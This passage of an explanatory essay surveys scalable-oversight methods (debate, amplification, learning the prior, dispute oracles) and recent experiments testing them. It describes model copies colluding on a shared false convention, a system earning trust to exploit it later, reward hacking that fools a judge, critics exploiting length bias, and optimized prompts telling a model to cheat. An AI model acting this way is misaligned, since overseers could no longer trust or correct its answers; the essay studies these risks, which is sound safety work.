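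2. Bob sees her forecast, adds what he knows and gives his own. Other forecasters follow in the same way.
3. After each forecast, a random draw decides whether the market ends, so nobody knows in advance who will be last.
4. The last forecast, r, takes the place of the truth. An earlier forecaster who said p loses (p − r)². The last few forecasters receive a fixed payment.

(The original design uses a logarithmic rule, but the squared difference leads to the same argument.)

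Alice does best by reporting the average value she expects r to have. Suppose she thinks the claim is 60 percent likely. She expects the others, if they are honest, to find evidence that moves the last forecast to either 90 or 30 percent, with equal probability. The average is 60 percent, so she should report what she believes. This always holds for a rational forecaster, because if she expected new evidence to raise her probability on average, she should have raised it already.

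The argument depends on the other forecasters being honest. If Alice expects every later forecaster to say 100 percent whatever the evidence shows, she should say 100 percent too. She then loses nothing, whereas in the honest market her expected loss was 0.3² = 0.09. The others reason the same way, so they all get the best possible score for a claim that may be false.

All parties can agree on a falsehood if they share a way of choosing answers that doesn't depend on the truth, and each expects the others to use it. People would usually have to conspire to do this, but copies of one model can do it without communicating, for example by all giving the answer that was most common in their training texts. The truth serum reduces the reward for some of these agreements, since an answer that everyone gives and everyone predicts is no more common than predicted. But if everyone swapped yes and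 no in both their answers and their predictions, they would get the same reward as for telling the truth, because the reward depends only on what they report.

### A market that votes on the facts

Polymarket has to pay real money according to what happened, and for most disputed questions it relies on UMA, a system that runs on a blockchain. Such a system is called a dispute oracle. In early 2025 the usual procedure was this:

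1. Someone proposes an outcome and puts up a bond, typically $750.
2. Anyone can challenge it within about two hours by putting up an equal bond. If nobody does, the proposal stands.
3. The first challenge leads to a new proposal. If someone challenges that one too, people who hold UMA's digital tokens vote, and each token counts as a vote.
4. Voters who side with the majority earn a reward, and the others lose a small part of their tokens. The winner of the dispute recovers the bond and takes half of the loser's.

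Like debate, this saves effort by examining only the claims that someone challenges. A challenger with no other interest in the result gains $375 or loses $750, so a challenge pays only if the chance of winning the vote is above two-thirds. The challenger therefore has to predict how people will vote, which may differ from what is true. The voters, too, earn more by predicting the majority than by reading the evidence correctly.

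In March 2025, traders on Polymarket had bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. The two governments had not signed one, but the token holders voted yes and the market paid those who had bet yes. Polymarket admitted that the result went against its users' expectations and its own clarification of the rules, but it refused refunds, saying the market had not failed. The governments signed a deal on April 30, a month after the deadline.

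Some users alleged that one holder had cast about five million tokens, roughly a quarter of the vote, through three accounts. A holder without a majority could still sway the result, because anyone who expects a large holder to vote yes has a financial reason to do the same. Later that year UMA restricted who could propose outcomes on Polymarket, which should prevent some careless proposals but doesn't change how the final vote works.

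A designer who adapts this procedure for AI debate should keep the bonds and challenges but leave the final decision to someone who has no stake in the result and is paid the same for either verdict. Copies of the debaters should not vote, because they may share a convention.

Occasional real checks can also break a shared convention. Suppose developers wait for the true outcome of a random share ε of claims and score the rest against the answer c that the other forecasters give. A forecaster who believes the probability is q then does best by reporting

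p = εq + (1 − ε)c.

If all the copies say 90 percent but believe 20 percent, and ε is 5 percent, the best report is 86.5 percent. If they all make this small change, c falls too, and the best report falls again. The gap between report and belief halves about every 14 rounds, and only an honest report of 20 percent is stable.

This works only if the forecasters cannot tell which claims the developers will check. They can often tell when a claim will never have an observable outcome, such as a claim about what someone was thinking, and they could keep to the convention on those claims while reporting honestly on the rest.

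## How amplification gathers knowledge no single person holds

HCH, the idealised limit of amplification, is a tree of people, who in the simplest version are all copies of one person. If she doesn't know what a Hungarian idiom means, a million copies of her don't know either, however they divide the question. They can combine what they know in new ways, but a fact that none of them knows has to come from outside the tree. Sometimes one of them can look it up, request an experiment or wait for the outcome, as a judge can in a debate. But much of an AI system's knowledge consists of patterns that nobody could look up, such as which Hungarian phrases sound natural or which patients recover from an operation. The system found these patterns in more examples than a person could ever read.

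### Translating a sentence in small pieces

Breaking up a question can even keep people from using knowledge they have. Christiano proposed showing each person in the tree only a very short text, because a longer one might confuse or manipulate them. In an online exchange in 2018, the computer scientist Wei Dai raised the case of a skilled translator, who can't write down most of what she knows about the two languages and can use it only by reading a sentence in context. That knowledge is almost useless if she sees only a single word. Dai could think of only one way for such a tree to match the best translation software, which was for each person to carry out one small step of the software's calculations by hand and ignore everything they knew about either language.

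Christiano thought people could translate better by first working out what a sentence means and then expressing that meaning in the other language. Dai gave him a twenty-word test sentence about "undisciplined children" who couldn't sit still. In Christiano's scheme, one person considers every way to cut the sentence in two. For each cut, they ask others what each half could mean and how plausible each meaning is, and then how plausible each combination of meanings is. The others can cut their halves in the same way. To interpret a short phrase, someone might ask whether it is an idiom, whether a rule of grammar could produce it, and which sentences in a large database use it similarly.

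The new facts come from the database. Nobody in the tree has to know an idiom in advance, as long as someone can find sentences that contain it and others can judge whether a proposed meaning fits those sentences.

This takes an enormous number of questions. A twenty-word sentence has 19 places for the first cut, and there are about 1.8 billion ways to keep cutting until only single words remain. But the sentence contains only 210 different runs of consecutive words, so a model that has learned what short phrases can mean avoids most of the repetition. Even so, Christiano wasn't sure the tree would produce a looser reading of the test sentence, that the undisciplined children tended to be restless. He thought finding it might take a very large search of the database, or a deliberate search for similar meanings that a writer could have confused.

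Dai objected that the model would have to learn linguistics in order to learn translation. Software could already learn to translate from pairs of matching sentences, but he knew of none that could learn to translate by applying linguistics. If an intermediate skill is harder to learn than the final one, amplification will fall behind ordinary training. Language models have since become good at answering questions about idioms and grammar, so translation is no longer a strong example of this problem. Dai also asked about predicting a property of a molecule, which ordinary training can learn from measurements. People in the tree would have to simulate the molecule in small steps using quantum mechanics, which they would have to discover first if they didn't already know it.

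Christiano accepted that amplification can use only skills the model can learn at each stage. He thought the people could use any pattern that predicts well, even one they couldn't explain, instead of simulating the molecule. He compared this to working out an unknown circuit of 20 logic gates in a sealed box, where someone who sees only the inputs and outputs eventually has to guess and check. But people who rely on a pattern they can't explain need some other reason to think it is safe.

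### Finding the part that was wrong

Dai also asked how the tree would learn from a mistake. Suppose a customer sends back a bad translation. In a neural network, a standard calculation shows how much each connection contributed to the error, and training adjusts them all. But the people in the tree don't change, and nothing shows which of perhaps millions of answers caused the error.

William Saunders, another AI safety researcher, suggested several fixes. The simplest was to run the tree several times with different approaches and compare the results. This catches random mistakes, but not an error that everyone shares, such as a mistaken idea in linguistics. Saunders agreed that without outside feedback, the people might have to reinvent linguistics to correct such an error.

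He also suggested giving them written background knowledge that they can edit after a mistake. In his example, the system breaks a vase after someone searches the notes for information about it and finds nothing. Someone then adds a note that vases are breakable, and the next search finds it. This repair is easy because a single missing fact caused the accident.

When the cause is less obvious, the people could work down from the top of the tree. One person compares the wrong translation with the right one and asks how each answer used to produce the wrong one would have to change. Others do the same for those answers, and so on. If they need to examine each answer only once, this takes about as much work as the translation did.

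The trouble is that several different changes can correct the same mistake. Suppose the people have to decide what "bank" means in "He waited by the bank". They score each meaning by multiplying how common it is by how well it fits the surrounding sentences:

- A place that keeps money: 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24
- The side of a river: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18

They choose the place that keeps money, and the customer says it should have been the river. The river would have won by 0.27 to 0.21 if 30 percent of uses referred to rivers instead of 20. It would also have won, by 0.18 to 0.16, if someone had rated the fit of the other meaning at 0.2 instead of 0.3. They can't tell from one mistake which number is wrong, or whether both are right and the sentence was just unusual. Which number they change matters, because changing how common the meanings are would affect every sentence with the word "bank".

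A programmer looking for the fault would check whether each intermediate result made sense. Dai pointed out that people who see only small pieces may not be able to do that. Saunders thought they could learn as neural networks do, by slightly changing every number that might be at fault and repeating this over many mistakes. After a hundred wrong translations, it might be clear whether the errors occur with the word "bank" or with a certain kind of sentence.

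Christiano didn't expect to use this mechanism. He warned that searching for the tree that does best on the data would bring back the usual dangers of machine learning. He preferred to add each failure to a store of experience that people consult when they make decisions. This approach still requires a way to learn from a store too large for anyone to read.

### Ramanujan's intuition

People sometimes can't explain how they know something. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results before he died in 1920, and he credited his family goddess with his insight. Mathematicians have since proved nearly all of them. In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Alex Zhu asks whether a tree of people could know everything known by an AI system that found theorems the way Ramanujan did. Zhu thinks explicit steps are enough to check such results but doubts they can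 reproduce the intuition behind them.

One of the puzzles Ramanujan solved concerns a street with houses numbered from 1 to n. The house numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as those to its right, and n is between 50 and 500. The condition simplifies to

x² = n(n + 1)/2.

The people in a tree could divide up the 451 possible values of n and find that n = 288 and x = 204 work, since both sides equal 41,616. Ramanujan immediately solved the puzzle for streets of every length with a continued fraction, an expression that generates a series of ordinary fractions. The people in the tree could check his solution, but they would not have found it by trying one street after another.

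Dai guessed that people would have to work out how the AI system finds theorems and then learn to reason the same way. That could take far more effort than the system needs, because they might first have to develop a new theory of how to reason about unproved mathematical statements. A commenter suggested accepting only the calculations that people can understand with limited extra effort. This would be safer, but it could exclude the most original results.

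Christiano replied that people may trust an intuition because it has been right before. If they check 100 of the system's results at random and find no errors, they can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 3 percent of its results are wrong. But this covers only the kind of result they can check. A system that is always right would have the same record as one that is right only when someone can check it. If people start out thinking the first is ten times as likely as the second, no number of successful checks should change that ratio. Christiano worried most about a system that tells the truth to earn people's trust and later exploits it.

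### Why statistics take so many steps

Facts about large collections of data are hard to establish even when every record is available. If Alice and Bob disagree about how much caffeine a million students buy on average, they would have to halve the data about 20 times to reach a single record, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Irving and colleagues point out that even an average requires a debate whose depth grows with the logarithm of the amount of data.

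Alice can't hide a false average by spreading the error thinly. If her average is 1 milligram too high, her average for at least one of the halves must be too high by 1 milligram or more, and the same is true at every split down to a single student. But honest mistakes can also happen at any split, and if each has an independent 1 percent chance of going wrong, all 20 go right only 82 percent of the time. The debaters could divide the data into 100 parts each time and reach a single record in three rounds, but Alice would have to supply 100 averages in each round and the judge would have to combine them. If the judge needs only an estimate, checking a random sample takes less work.

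Amplification needs much more work than debate here. In a debate, Bob chooses the half he thinks is wrong, and the debaters ignore the other half. In ordinary amplification nobody points to an error, so people have to combine all the records, which takes 999,999 additions if each person adds two numbers. Irving and colleagues describe a similar difference for the vacation question. If the judge can compare any two places, a debate needs only two statements, because Alice names a place and Bob wins if he can name a better one. With amplification, people have to compare places in pairs, then compare the winners, until one is left. The difference disappears if developers train the part of the system that asks subquestions to look for errors in the answers.

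Halving works for any statistic that people can calculate from sums. To find the correlation between coffee and examination marks, for example, they need the number of students and five totals. If Alice claims that the median is 150 milligrams, they can count how many students buy less. But she has to know the totals for any subset that Bob chooses. A model trained on the records may have learned that coffee and marks are correlated without remembering the records, so it could state the pattern but not give the totals needed to defend it. The procedure also tests only patterns that someone has thought of.

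### Learning the prior

In *Learning the prior*, Christiano (2020) proposed a way for people to use patterns from data that none of them has read. He starts with a set D of questions with known answers, such as forecasting questions from recent years, and a set D* of new questions about the years ahead.

If both sets are small, someone can study D and answer the questions in D*. If D* is large, that person can answer a random sample of it, and a model can learn to imitate those answers and deal with the rest. If D is too large to study, the person needs a summary of what it teaches. Christiano calls this summary Z. It might be a few pages of background assumptions, methods of forecasting and estimates of important quantities. The developers search for the text that maximises

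log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y|x, Z),

where the sum covers every question x in D and its answer y. Prior(Z) is how plausible people find the text before they see the data. The other term, f(y|x, Z), is the probability they would give to answer y if they took everything in the text as true. People supply both judgements, and they consider only one question at a time.

The search would need far more judgements than people could make, so models learn to imitate them. In outline, the procedure is this:

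1. People rate the plausibility of some candidate texts. They also use the texts to judge possible answers to questions from D.
2. Models learn to predict these judgements, and the developers use the models to search for a text with a higher total.
3. As the search reaches new texts, people judge some of those too, so that the models stay accurate.
4. People use the best text, Z*, to answer a random sample of the questions in D*.
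5. A final model learns to imitate these answers and answers the remaining questions.

Adding log probabilities is the same as multiplying probabilities, so by Bayes' rule the search looks for the text people would consider most probable if they could take all the data into account. The text can also express uncertainty, for instance with an estimate that each infected person infects between two and three others.

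Ordinary training also favours some patterns over others, but which ones depends on the network's design and the training method, and they may be very different from those a person finds plausible. In Christiano's scheme, people decide how to apply the lessons from the old questions to the new ones, and the final model only has to imitate those people on questions from the same pool as its training sample. He hoped this would deal with much of the problem of inaccessible information, because the knowledge would be in a text that people use instead of a network they have to query.

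### The husky on the snow

Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano, calls it imitative generalisation. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, she explains it with photographs of dogs. The people who label the photographs know what a dog is but can't tell the breeds apart. Every husky in the photographs with known labels is on snow, but some huskies in the new photographs are on grass. A neural network trained on the first set might learn to recognise snow instead of huskies.

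Suppose the search compares two texts. One describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. The other tells people to answer "husky" whenever the lower half of the picture is mostly white. With either text, people give the correct label a probability of 95 percent on each of 100 labelled photographs. Before seeing the photographs, they consider the description of the dog much more plausible.

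| | Description of the dog | White-picture rule |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Log of the prior | −4.6 | −13.8 |
| Sum of the logs for 100 photographs | −5.1 | −5.1 |
| Total | −9.7 | −18.9 |

The description has the higher total, so the people receive it before they label the new photographs. When they see a husky on grass, they recognise a fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. The final model learns from their labels, which include huskies on grass.

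The prior decides between the two texts here because both fit the photographs equally well. But the white-picture rule is easier to apply than a description of a dog, so people using it might give the correct label a 97 percent chance. With 1,000 photographs, the total would be −44.3 for the rule and −55.9 for the description. The false rule would score higher because every photograph adds to the total but the prior counts only once. Three huskies on grass among the labelled photographs would reverse the result if people using the rule gave "husky" only a 1 percent chance in each case. Otherwise, the developers need a description that fits the data about as well as the false rule.

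### A library nobody reads whole

A few pages can't hold everything that a large model learns. Christiano therefore suggested letting Z grow to the size of a library and using debate or amplification to consult it. Two debaters would argue about the best answer to x, assuming that everything in the library is true, and each could quote passages that support its case. *Notes on Learning the Prior* compares this to answering questions with a few hours to consult Wikipedia. The person doesn't need to have read all of it or to understand the parts unrelated to the question.

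If a library were too long to write down, another model could produce any passage on request. Christiano thought a long flat text would be hard to work with, and preferred a tree in which each complicated object refers to slightly simpler ones, down to ones a person can read.

Consulting the library is easier than judging how plausible it is as a whole. In *Learning the smooth prior*, Geoffrey Irving, Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger discuss four sentences that describe a husky in slightly different words, such as "large" in one and "big" in another. Suppose each has a 90 percent chance of being true. They are almost certainly all true or all false, so the chance that all four are true is also about 90 percent. Multiplying the probabilities as if they were independent would give 66 percent. Adding a sentence about the colour of tomatoes that also has a 90 percent chance lowers the correct figure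 to about 81 percent, because it has nothing to do with huskies.

A library would contain a huge number of sentences, ranging from independent to nearly equivalent. If a thousand independent sentences are each 99 percent likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 1 in 23,000. If the thousand sentences are versions of the same sentence, that chance is close to 99 percent. A dishonest debater could therefore make a good library seem very improbable by choosing related passages that look independent.

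Shah suggested settling this by debate. Alice gives the whole text a probability of 10⁻³⁰, with 10⁻¹³ for the first half and 10⁻¹⁷ for the second half if the first is true. Bob says the second half should be 10⁻¹¹, making the total 10⁻²⁴. They keep dividing the text until their disagreement is about a single sentence. The judge then has to say how likely that sentence is if all the others are true, and may need to know how it relates to the rest of the library. Irving didn't know what form the debate could take at that point for a person to be able to judge it.

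He hoped that people could estimate the probability of the whole from judgements about a few sentences at a time. *Notes on Learning the Prior* shows with a four-sided die that this can't always work. Consider three statements:

- The number is 1 or 2.
- The number is 1 or 3.
- The number is 1 or 4.

Suppose someone rolls a fair four-sided die and we consider three statements, "the number is 1 or 2", "the number is 1 or 3" and "the number is 1 or 4". Each is true half the time. Any two are true together a quarter of the time, and so are all three, when the die shows 1. If the last statement were "the number is 2 or 3" instead, the probabilities for single statements and for pairs would stay the same, but all three could never be true at once. Someone who considered only two statements at a time couldn't tell these cases apart.

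If people could solve this problem, a single library would penalize contradictions that judges of separate debates could miss. Irving borrows an example from the economist Tyler Cowen, who says that government stimulus makes sense only if businesses readily increase supply, and higher minimum wages make sense only if they don't. A model could argue for stimulus in one debate and for higher minimum wages in another without either judge noticing the conflict. If both arguments have to come from one library, the contradiction lowers the library's probability. Hubinger suggested a simpler way to catch such contradictions, by letting a debater point out what its opponent would have said about a different question.

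### Searches, words and rare failures

Finding a good text may be much harder than training a network. Training can improve a network through tiny changes to its connections, but a text can't be changed that gradually, because altering one word can reverse its meaning. Barnes and Christiano suggest having people propose texts and training a model to imitate how they do it, so that the search tries ideas a person might have had.

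Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. Most people learn to recognise a dog breed more easily from a few pictures than from a description. Barnes imagines a blind person labelling the dog pictures using only written instructions. These would have to explain how to find edges and shapes from the brightness of each pixel, and would be extremely long. Diagrams might help people with sight, but it is less clear what would help anyone predict how a protein folds.

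Barnes therefore considers making Z a neural network with written labels. A label might say that one unit responds to dogs' ears and another to huskies. The blind person could then run the network and reason about ears, tails and coats. The labels have to be true, though, and calling a snow detector a "husky detector" would fit the training photographs perfectly. People might notice the error from the network's structure, because the supposed husky detector would respond only to snow, not to ears or a tail. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Christiano has also come to think that Z would need to resemble the network that ordinary training produces. If so, success depends on whether people can learn to understand such networks.

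Developers will be reluctant to use the scheme if it costs much more than ordinary training or gives worse answers. Christiano recognised that a person with a few pages of notes wouldn't forecast as well as someone who had practised on the data for years, let alone a network trained on all of it. Replacing the few pages with a library might close this gap, but makes the search harder. Barnes said in 2021 that she knew of no version that seemed likely to work, only impractical ones that would do roughly the right thing.

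Even a successful version would guarantee good answers only on average. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo imagined a final model that trains on N answers and then answers 10N questions from the same pool. Each time, it has a 1/(10N) chance of giving a catastrophic answer. Such answers would probably not show up in training, but for large N the model has about a 63 percent chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that developers would need other methods to prevent such rare failures. He also expected the final model to be as easy to fool with specially altered images as other image classifiers are. With his scheme, developers would at least know what a good answer looks like, which they need to know before they can search for bad ones.

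### Experiments with learned text

Few researchers have tested these ideas, and there seems to be no published experiment on the whole scheme. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) describes a small-scale system that does something similar. It learns a concept from a few examples by considering hypotheses written in ordinary language. Its prior comes from human judgements, as in Christiano's formula. However, it checks how well a hypothesis fits the examples by translating it into a Python program instead of asking people to apply it. That works for concepts that a short program can express, but not for recognising a husky.

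More recent work suggests that searching over text is less hopeless than it seemed in 2020. *GEPA* (2025) presents a method that improves a language model's written instructions without changing its weights. A second language model reads examples of the first model's work and their scores, then proposes better instructions. The method keeps the instructions that score best and repeats the process. It can outperform reinforcement learning, and it beat the leading earlier method of this kind by 12 percent on AIME 2025, a set of competition math problems.

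*Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* is the closest successor to learning the prior as of late 2026. The researchers used GEPA to optimize prompts for tasks where a model could get a high score by exploiting loopholes in the scoring. When cheating raised the score, the instructions GEPA produced told the model to cheat and explained how in plain language. The researchers could then delete those passages, which made the model behave better while keeping much of the legitimate improvement. They call methods of this kind "legible learning" because people can read what the system learns. A commenter noted the similarity to imitative generalisation.

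But the method leaves out both human judgements in Christiano's formula. During the search, nobody rates how plausible the instructions are, and a language model follows them in place of a person. Instructions can therefore score well because of how that model happens to respond to certain words. Someone who reads them can remove a bad strategy only if the words mean the same to the reader as to the model.

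## Testing the whole arrangement before relying on it

A debate scheme can give wrong answers even when each of its parts works on its own. For example, software may correctly verify a quote, but the judge may ignore it because the other debater writes more confidently. To find such failures, developers have to run complete debates on questions whose answers they know but the judge doesn't.

### Setting the questions

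The judge must not be able to pick out the true version of a claim from its wording or from general knowledge. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) selected 121 claims about COVID-19 from a collection that experts had checked against journal articles. They looked for claims that had a plausible-sounding false version, could be settled by reliable sources, and had an answer that was unlikely to change soon.

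Before the debate, the judge should say which version seems right and how sure they are, so that the testers can separate what the judge learned from what the judge already knew. The testers then assign one debater the true version and the other the false one. Current models can argue the false side weakly. In the experiment with invented continents, the debater for the false answer conceded one of its opponent's main points. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) told each debater to keep to one consistent position on the wider topic, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise say the same thing in different words. Assigning sides tests whether the judge can recognise the truth, but it doesn't show how often debaters would lie if they could choose their own answers.

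The testers should report errors separately for each class of fact. Suppose a test has 80 questions about documents, of which the judge gets 95 percent right, and 20 forecasts, of which the judge gets 60 percent right. The overall accuracy is 88 percent, but if half of the disputes in real use are forecasts, it will fall to about 78 percent. Each class also needs enough questions. A judge who makes no mistakes on 20 questions could still have an error rate as high as 14 percent, and it takes about 300 questions without a mistake to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 percent. More are needed if some of the questions rest on the same source.

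Testers can use past events to test how the arrangement handles forecasts, if they guard against leaked answers. They can't test it on facts that nobody ever observes, because they don't know the answers either. A good score on other classes of facts is no evidence of how well the arrangement handles these.

### Choosing a fair comparison

The simplest baseline is the judge's answer before any debate. Most researchers also compare debate with consultancy, the single-adviser arrangement used in the hidden-story experiments. Consultancy is easy to beat because the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time.

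Open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend, can be too hard for other methods to beat, because the judge can do well just by trusting an adviser that is usually right. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a hypothetical procedure called OpenTrust, in which the judge believes whatever the adviser chooses to say. On a sample of school mathematics problems, the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer more than 90 percent of the time, so OpenTrust would look excellent even though it would offer no protection against a model that lied.

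They suggest measuring how much better an AI system does by arguing for the truth. Let p₁ be the probability the judge gives to the true answer after the system has argued for it, and p₀ the probability the judge gives to the false answer after the system has argued for that instead. The agent score difference is

log p₁ − log p₀.

If the judge believes a truthful system with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logarithms of those probabilities is about 0.29. When the difference is zero, as it is under OpenTrust, a system gains as much by lying as by telling the truth. The measure assumes that a model told to lie lies about as well as one that has learned to lie, which may not be true.

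Competition between the advisers is also worth testing. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which two AI advisers resolve their disagreement step by step. Cooperation improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3 percent on average but worsened two stronger judges' results by 3.7 and 2.8 percent.

### When the judge lacks the facts

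Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 people as judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. In each debate, two copies of the model GPT-4o, both supplied with reference sources, argued about a claim for three rounds, and the judge could question them. Over 448 debates, the judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent. Over 448 sessions with a single adviser, which was assigned the wrong answer about half the time, accuracy fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent.

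The average for the single adviser combines two very different results. Judges finished with the right answer 84 percent of the time when the adviser was right and 37 percent of the time when the adviser was wrong. The adviser therefore persuaded 84 percent of judges with the truth and 63 percent with a falsehood. If we use these shares as probabilities, the agent score difference is 0.29. For debate, the shares are 70.1 and 29.9 percent and the difference is 0.85, so lying was a much worse strategy in debate than for a single adviser.

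The judges were still overconfident. Their stated confidence had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after hearing one adviser, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50 percent. A developer who relied on the judges' stated confidence after a debate would have done only slightly better than one who assumed 50 percent every time.

Carro and colleagues asked about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft or merely supported early research. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers collected 507 decisions from people under several arrangements, and each person judged only one debate.

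With one judge per debate, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent (p = 0.028), while with a single adviser it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The rise after debate looks larger than in the COVID-19 study, but the judges started below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so some of the gain may have come from people dropping a misleading first impression without recognising the truth. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, and 92 people guessing would do at least as well as the debate group about one time in eleven. The 9-point gap between the two groups' final scores could easily be chance. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that debate corrects false beliefs, but weak evidence that one judge's verdict is reliable.

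When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Confidence also helped in deciding which verdicts to keep. In a larger pool of judges who had read debates, 61 percent were right overall, compared with 75 percent of those who put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Only 28 percent of the verdicts met that threshold, so the rest would have to stay undecided.

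The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that drop could be due to chance. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Carro and colleagues think that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and the larger models probably had many of the facts already. A developer who plans to replace human judges with a model therefore has to test that model too.

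Both studies tested claims about the world, but only about things that people had already recorded, not future events, new experiments or instrument readings. Neither study broke down its results by class of fact. The answers in the COVID-19 study came from the published literature, so the test can't detect a case where that literature is wrong. Carro and colleagues wrote their own statements, which no outside experts checked. Their AI judges made more than 75,000 decisions, but all on the same 100 pairs of statements, so we can infer little from the large number about how the results would change with other facts. In the earlier hidden-story experiments, the judge also lacked the facts, but the text determined what was true.

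### When the judge sees everything

Other recent experiments show the judge all the relevant material and test whether debate helps it reason. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer, another copy of it agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model ruled on whether the answer was correct. The researchers scored the judge using macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones.

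In three of the five pairs of models the researchers tried, adding the critic raised this score by 14 to 16 points over the proposer alone. One of those gains shrank to 7 points when they simplified the judge's instructions. In the other two pairs, the critic made no measurable difference.

To succeed, debate needed a critic that was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a judge that checked the critic's objection instead of merely summarising it. Where debate failed, judges checked less once a critic took part. Among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, one of these judges checked for itself in 67 to 82 percent when only the proposer took part, but in 16 to 31 percent when a critic did too. This explanation is plausible but not established, because it rests on only five pairs.

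*When does debate help a weak judge?*, the same researchers' shorter account of these experiments, describes a case where debate helped. The task was to build a tree, a branching diagram, with n points and branch sizes that add up to s. The proposer's program rejected totals below n, but the critic objected that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. The judge tried n = 3 and s = 3, saw that the total had to be at least 5, and rejected the program it had accepted without a critic. Further rebuttals rarely changed a verdict, so one answer and one independent critique may be enough at this stage.

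A judge can check an objection to a program by working through the program, but needs the laboratory's records or some other trusted source to check an objection about what a laboratory did. Without such a source, the judge may have to take the objection on trust, and these results can't show how well judges would do in that case.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* deals only with mathematics, but unlike the other experiments, it tests what happens when models train to win. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, one model's verdicts provide the reward for another. Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing the task well. The researchers trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition problems, with a weaker model as the judge. They used the true answers only to measure the results, not in training.

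When the judge saw only the proposed solution, the model learned to fool it, and reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Adding a critic that was rewarded more when the solution failed kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy from 72.6 to 74.7 percent. Training on the true answers reached an accuracy of 77.3 percent, so the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap. With the critic, accuracy also stayed close to its peak, which matters more to a developer because, without known answers, nobody could tell when to stop a training run that was getting worse.

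In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. The researchers think critics will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. A test of untrained debaters is therefore out of date once training starts, and developers need to repeat it as training goes on.

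### Judges who look for agreement

Judges with access to outside sources may still use them badly. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. They gave 106 people 48 questions about surgery, law and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, people saw GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time.

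After their research, people were more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Perhaps they found support for some of its claims and took that as support for its conclusion. They were right 74 percent of the time, or 73 percent if they also received the AI's suggestions about what to look up. The AI was right 75 percent of the time, so they would have done as well by accepting all its answers. Ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer were right 73 percent of the time.

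In another experiment, 192 people talked to a chatbot about difficult questions, and half of them first read its arguments for both answers. Reading the arguments made no significant difference to accuracy overall, but it did raise accuracy on the questions the chatbot had answered wrongly. The researchers had not planned that second comparison.

These studies used factual questions, so they are relevant to how a judge would use a document or a search engine. Developers can reduce the problem by not telling the judge which answer the system prefers. The judge may still guess it, especially if the question is whether the system is safe. Tests should therefore include cases where the judge knows the system's answer and that answer is wrong.

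### A safety case and its weak point

In a safety case, developers set out their reasons and evidence for believing that a system won't cause serious harm where they plan to use it. The debate-based sketch by Buhl and colleagues concerns an AI research agent in an isolated datacentre. It rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share ε′ of cases.
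3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. Errors at the rate ε can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

Buhl and colleagues don't put a number on ε. The tolerable error rate depends on how many bad actions the agent would need to do serious harm. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions before the developers reset it, ε is 0.1 percent, and sabotaging a research project takes 30 bad actions. On average, the agent would take 10 bad actions, and if errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more is about one in four million. But the average error rate would also be 0.1 percent if every action is bad in one run out of a thousand and no action is bad in the rest, and then the chance of sabotage is one in a thousand.

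The second claim compares real debates with an imaginary one, called M, in which the debaters explore every possible argument and the judge rules on each. A real debate follows one branch and should give nearly the same answer as M. For that answer to be true, M must be reliable, so the judge's input must be good. The human judges must not be systematically wrong about reality, and the model that imitates them must not systematically differ from them. Random mistakes should cancel out during training, but systematic ones will not.

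Suppose every judge trusts a database of drug trials that lists a useless drug as effective. The error enters through the judge's input to M, so a real debate that reproduces M perfectly will reproduce the error. Exploring more arguments won't remove it, because every judge accepts the entry. Skilled debaters make the problem worse because they learn to cite the database, and further training with the same judges reinforces the habit. The fourth claim allows for mistakes, and Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that each has the worst possible effect. But if the developers estimated ε from the judges' own verdicts, they will have counted this answer as correct.

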